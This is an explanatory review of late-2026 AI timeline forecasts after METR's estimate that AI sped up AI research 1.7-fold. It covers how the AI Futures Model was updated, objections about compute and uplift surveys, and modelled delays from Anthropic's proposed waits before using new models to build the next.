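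In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this figure with their August forecasts. Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The *AI 2027* scenario, which the group had come to see as too fast, did not reach that pace until five months later. The December 2025 model had predicted later dates mainly because it assumed smaller speed-ups at this stage, so if METR is right, that correction was too large.

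The 1.7 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With the same 80% share, those totals imply AI speed-ups of 1.1, 2.5 and 1.3, respectively. According to METR, the figure for all companies may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

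### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues updated the forecast by discarding the runs that did not match METR's estimate, without changing the model or its parameter ranges. The median date for a SAR in the remaining runs was February 2027, three months away.

Filtering is a standard way to learn from new data, because each run is a guess about how AI research works and runs that fit the data deserve more weight. But when fewer than one run in 25 comes close to the observation, the runs that remain tend to be unusual in several ways at once. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. People who work with these systems could check that directly, and if it is false, the February date loses much of its support.

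The result also depended on how many observations the runs had to match. When Lifland and colleagues added an estimated speed-up of 1.2 for May 2026, the dates moved later. Many runs that reached 1.7 in November had risen faster than the two estimates imply.

Suppose one run rises from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, and another rises from 1.1 to 1.7. The extra speed from AI, which is the amount above 1, doubles every 3.3 months in the first run and every 2.1 months in the second. If both trends continue, the first run reaches 2.3 in February and the second reaches about 2.9. The November figure alone cannot distinguish the two runs, even though the following year would be very different in each.

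Matching runs to an exact figure can also give a noisy estimate too much weight. As a simple example, suppose the true speed-up is either 1.7, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.2. If METR's evidence is three times as likely under 1.7 as under 1.2, the probability of 1.7 rises only to 11%. The evidence would have to be 24 times as likely to raise it to 50%. Trusting either the August model or the measurement should therefore have meant doubting the other, but filtering the runs keeps both. Lifland and colleagues tried other parameters and equations to find the model's mistake, but reached no firm conclusion.

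They also relied on simpler methods, most of which ignore any further speed-up from automation:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs matching 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help to researchers per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for the share of its tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
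| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method does not need the speed-up to keep growing, so it is good evidence that an early date doesn't require an explosive curve. But it is still a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and like most of the other methods, it extrapolates from one company's recent figures. If 2026 was an unusually good year for Anthropic, the dates in nearly all the rows are too early.

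All the forecasters now expected a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In the model, a SAR comes after the Automated Coder, which Lifland had given only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. His August range spanned 43 years, but most of that was on the late side, so it did little to prepare readers for this revision toward earlier dates.

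### Objections to the November forecast

Others drew similar conclusions from the same report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecast dates should move earlier but put the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, because small differences in acceleration can change the date greatly. Since all of them were reacting to METR's figures, their agreement adds no evidence that the figures are right.

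Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed position. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

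Tadepalli also doubted the reports of very high uplift. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated it at as much as 12-fold. In Greenblatt's model, an overall speed-up of about 1.6 requires a sevenfold uplift. Tadepalli calculated that a company with a true sevenfold uplift would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. OpenAI's researchers, asked a similar question, would on average give up about 40% of their colleagues to keep the AI, which implies an uplift of 1.3 and an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12.

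This comparison is a useful check on the polls, but it probably understates the uplift from AI. OpenAI asked about losing its newest models and falling back on GPT-5.2, not about working without AI. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies.

The other objection concerns the model's structure. A SAR is superhuman only at AI research, and the AI Futures Model treats the remaining progress to a TED-AI as more of the same research. People who expect a long gap between the two often think that AI will need data from the outside world that research alone cannot supply. METR measured the speed of AI research, so its results cannot show whether they are right. Tadepalli's point weakens the forecast for TED-AI much more than the one for SAR.

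### Testing policies in the model

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, and had delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Model to estimate what each measure would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model for a later milestone.

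| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not given |

The six-week training delay pushed back what Lifland called dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This estimate assumes that the company's other research continues during the delay, so its discoveries are ready to use when training starts. Lifland thought the true delay would be slightly longer. The estimate also depends on a recent change to the equations, because until August the model applied software improvements without requiring a new training run.

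The 60- and 90-day figures assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland called generous. If companies could exempt minor upgrades, they would lose less time. The 14-day figures assume a company follows the rule throughout, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment.

The rule resembles the deployment lag in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), under which a company must do its AI research with models of a certain age. Research carries on with the older model, which is only slightly worse, and this is why Gould and Bostock found such a short delay. A much simpler equation than the AI Futures Model reproduces the pattern. Let capability x grow in proportion to the capability of the AI that does the research, and let that AI be w months old:

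dx/dt = r × x(t − w).

Growth then settles at a rate s, where s = r × e^(−s·w). If capability would double every 6 months without a wait, a two-month wait lengthens the doubling time to about 7.3 months. An eightfold increase, which is three doublings, then takes 21.8 months instead of 18, a delay of 3.8 months. Later milestones need more doublings, so they are delayed longer.

In this equation, the delay hardly depends on how fast AI is progressing. If capability would otherwise double every 3 months, the eightfold increase takes half as long, but the two-month wait still delays it by 3.5 months. The estimated delays may therefore be more reliable than the model's dates, which moved by years during 2026. Jackson and colleagues argue that for many decisions, whether models rank the options in the same order matters more than whether they agree on the numbers. So far, the ranking here comes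 from only one model, because Gould and Bostock used the same model as Lifland.

The delays in the table depend on how much of the progress comes from AI. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing power explains much of the acceleration, holding back the newest model would slow research less, and these delays are too long.

Amodei had argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock concluded that the proposed waits would not gain that much time. In the simple equation, with capability doubling every six months, delaying an eightfold increase by a year would require a wait of more than seven months for every new model.
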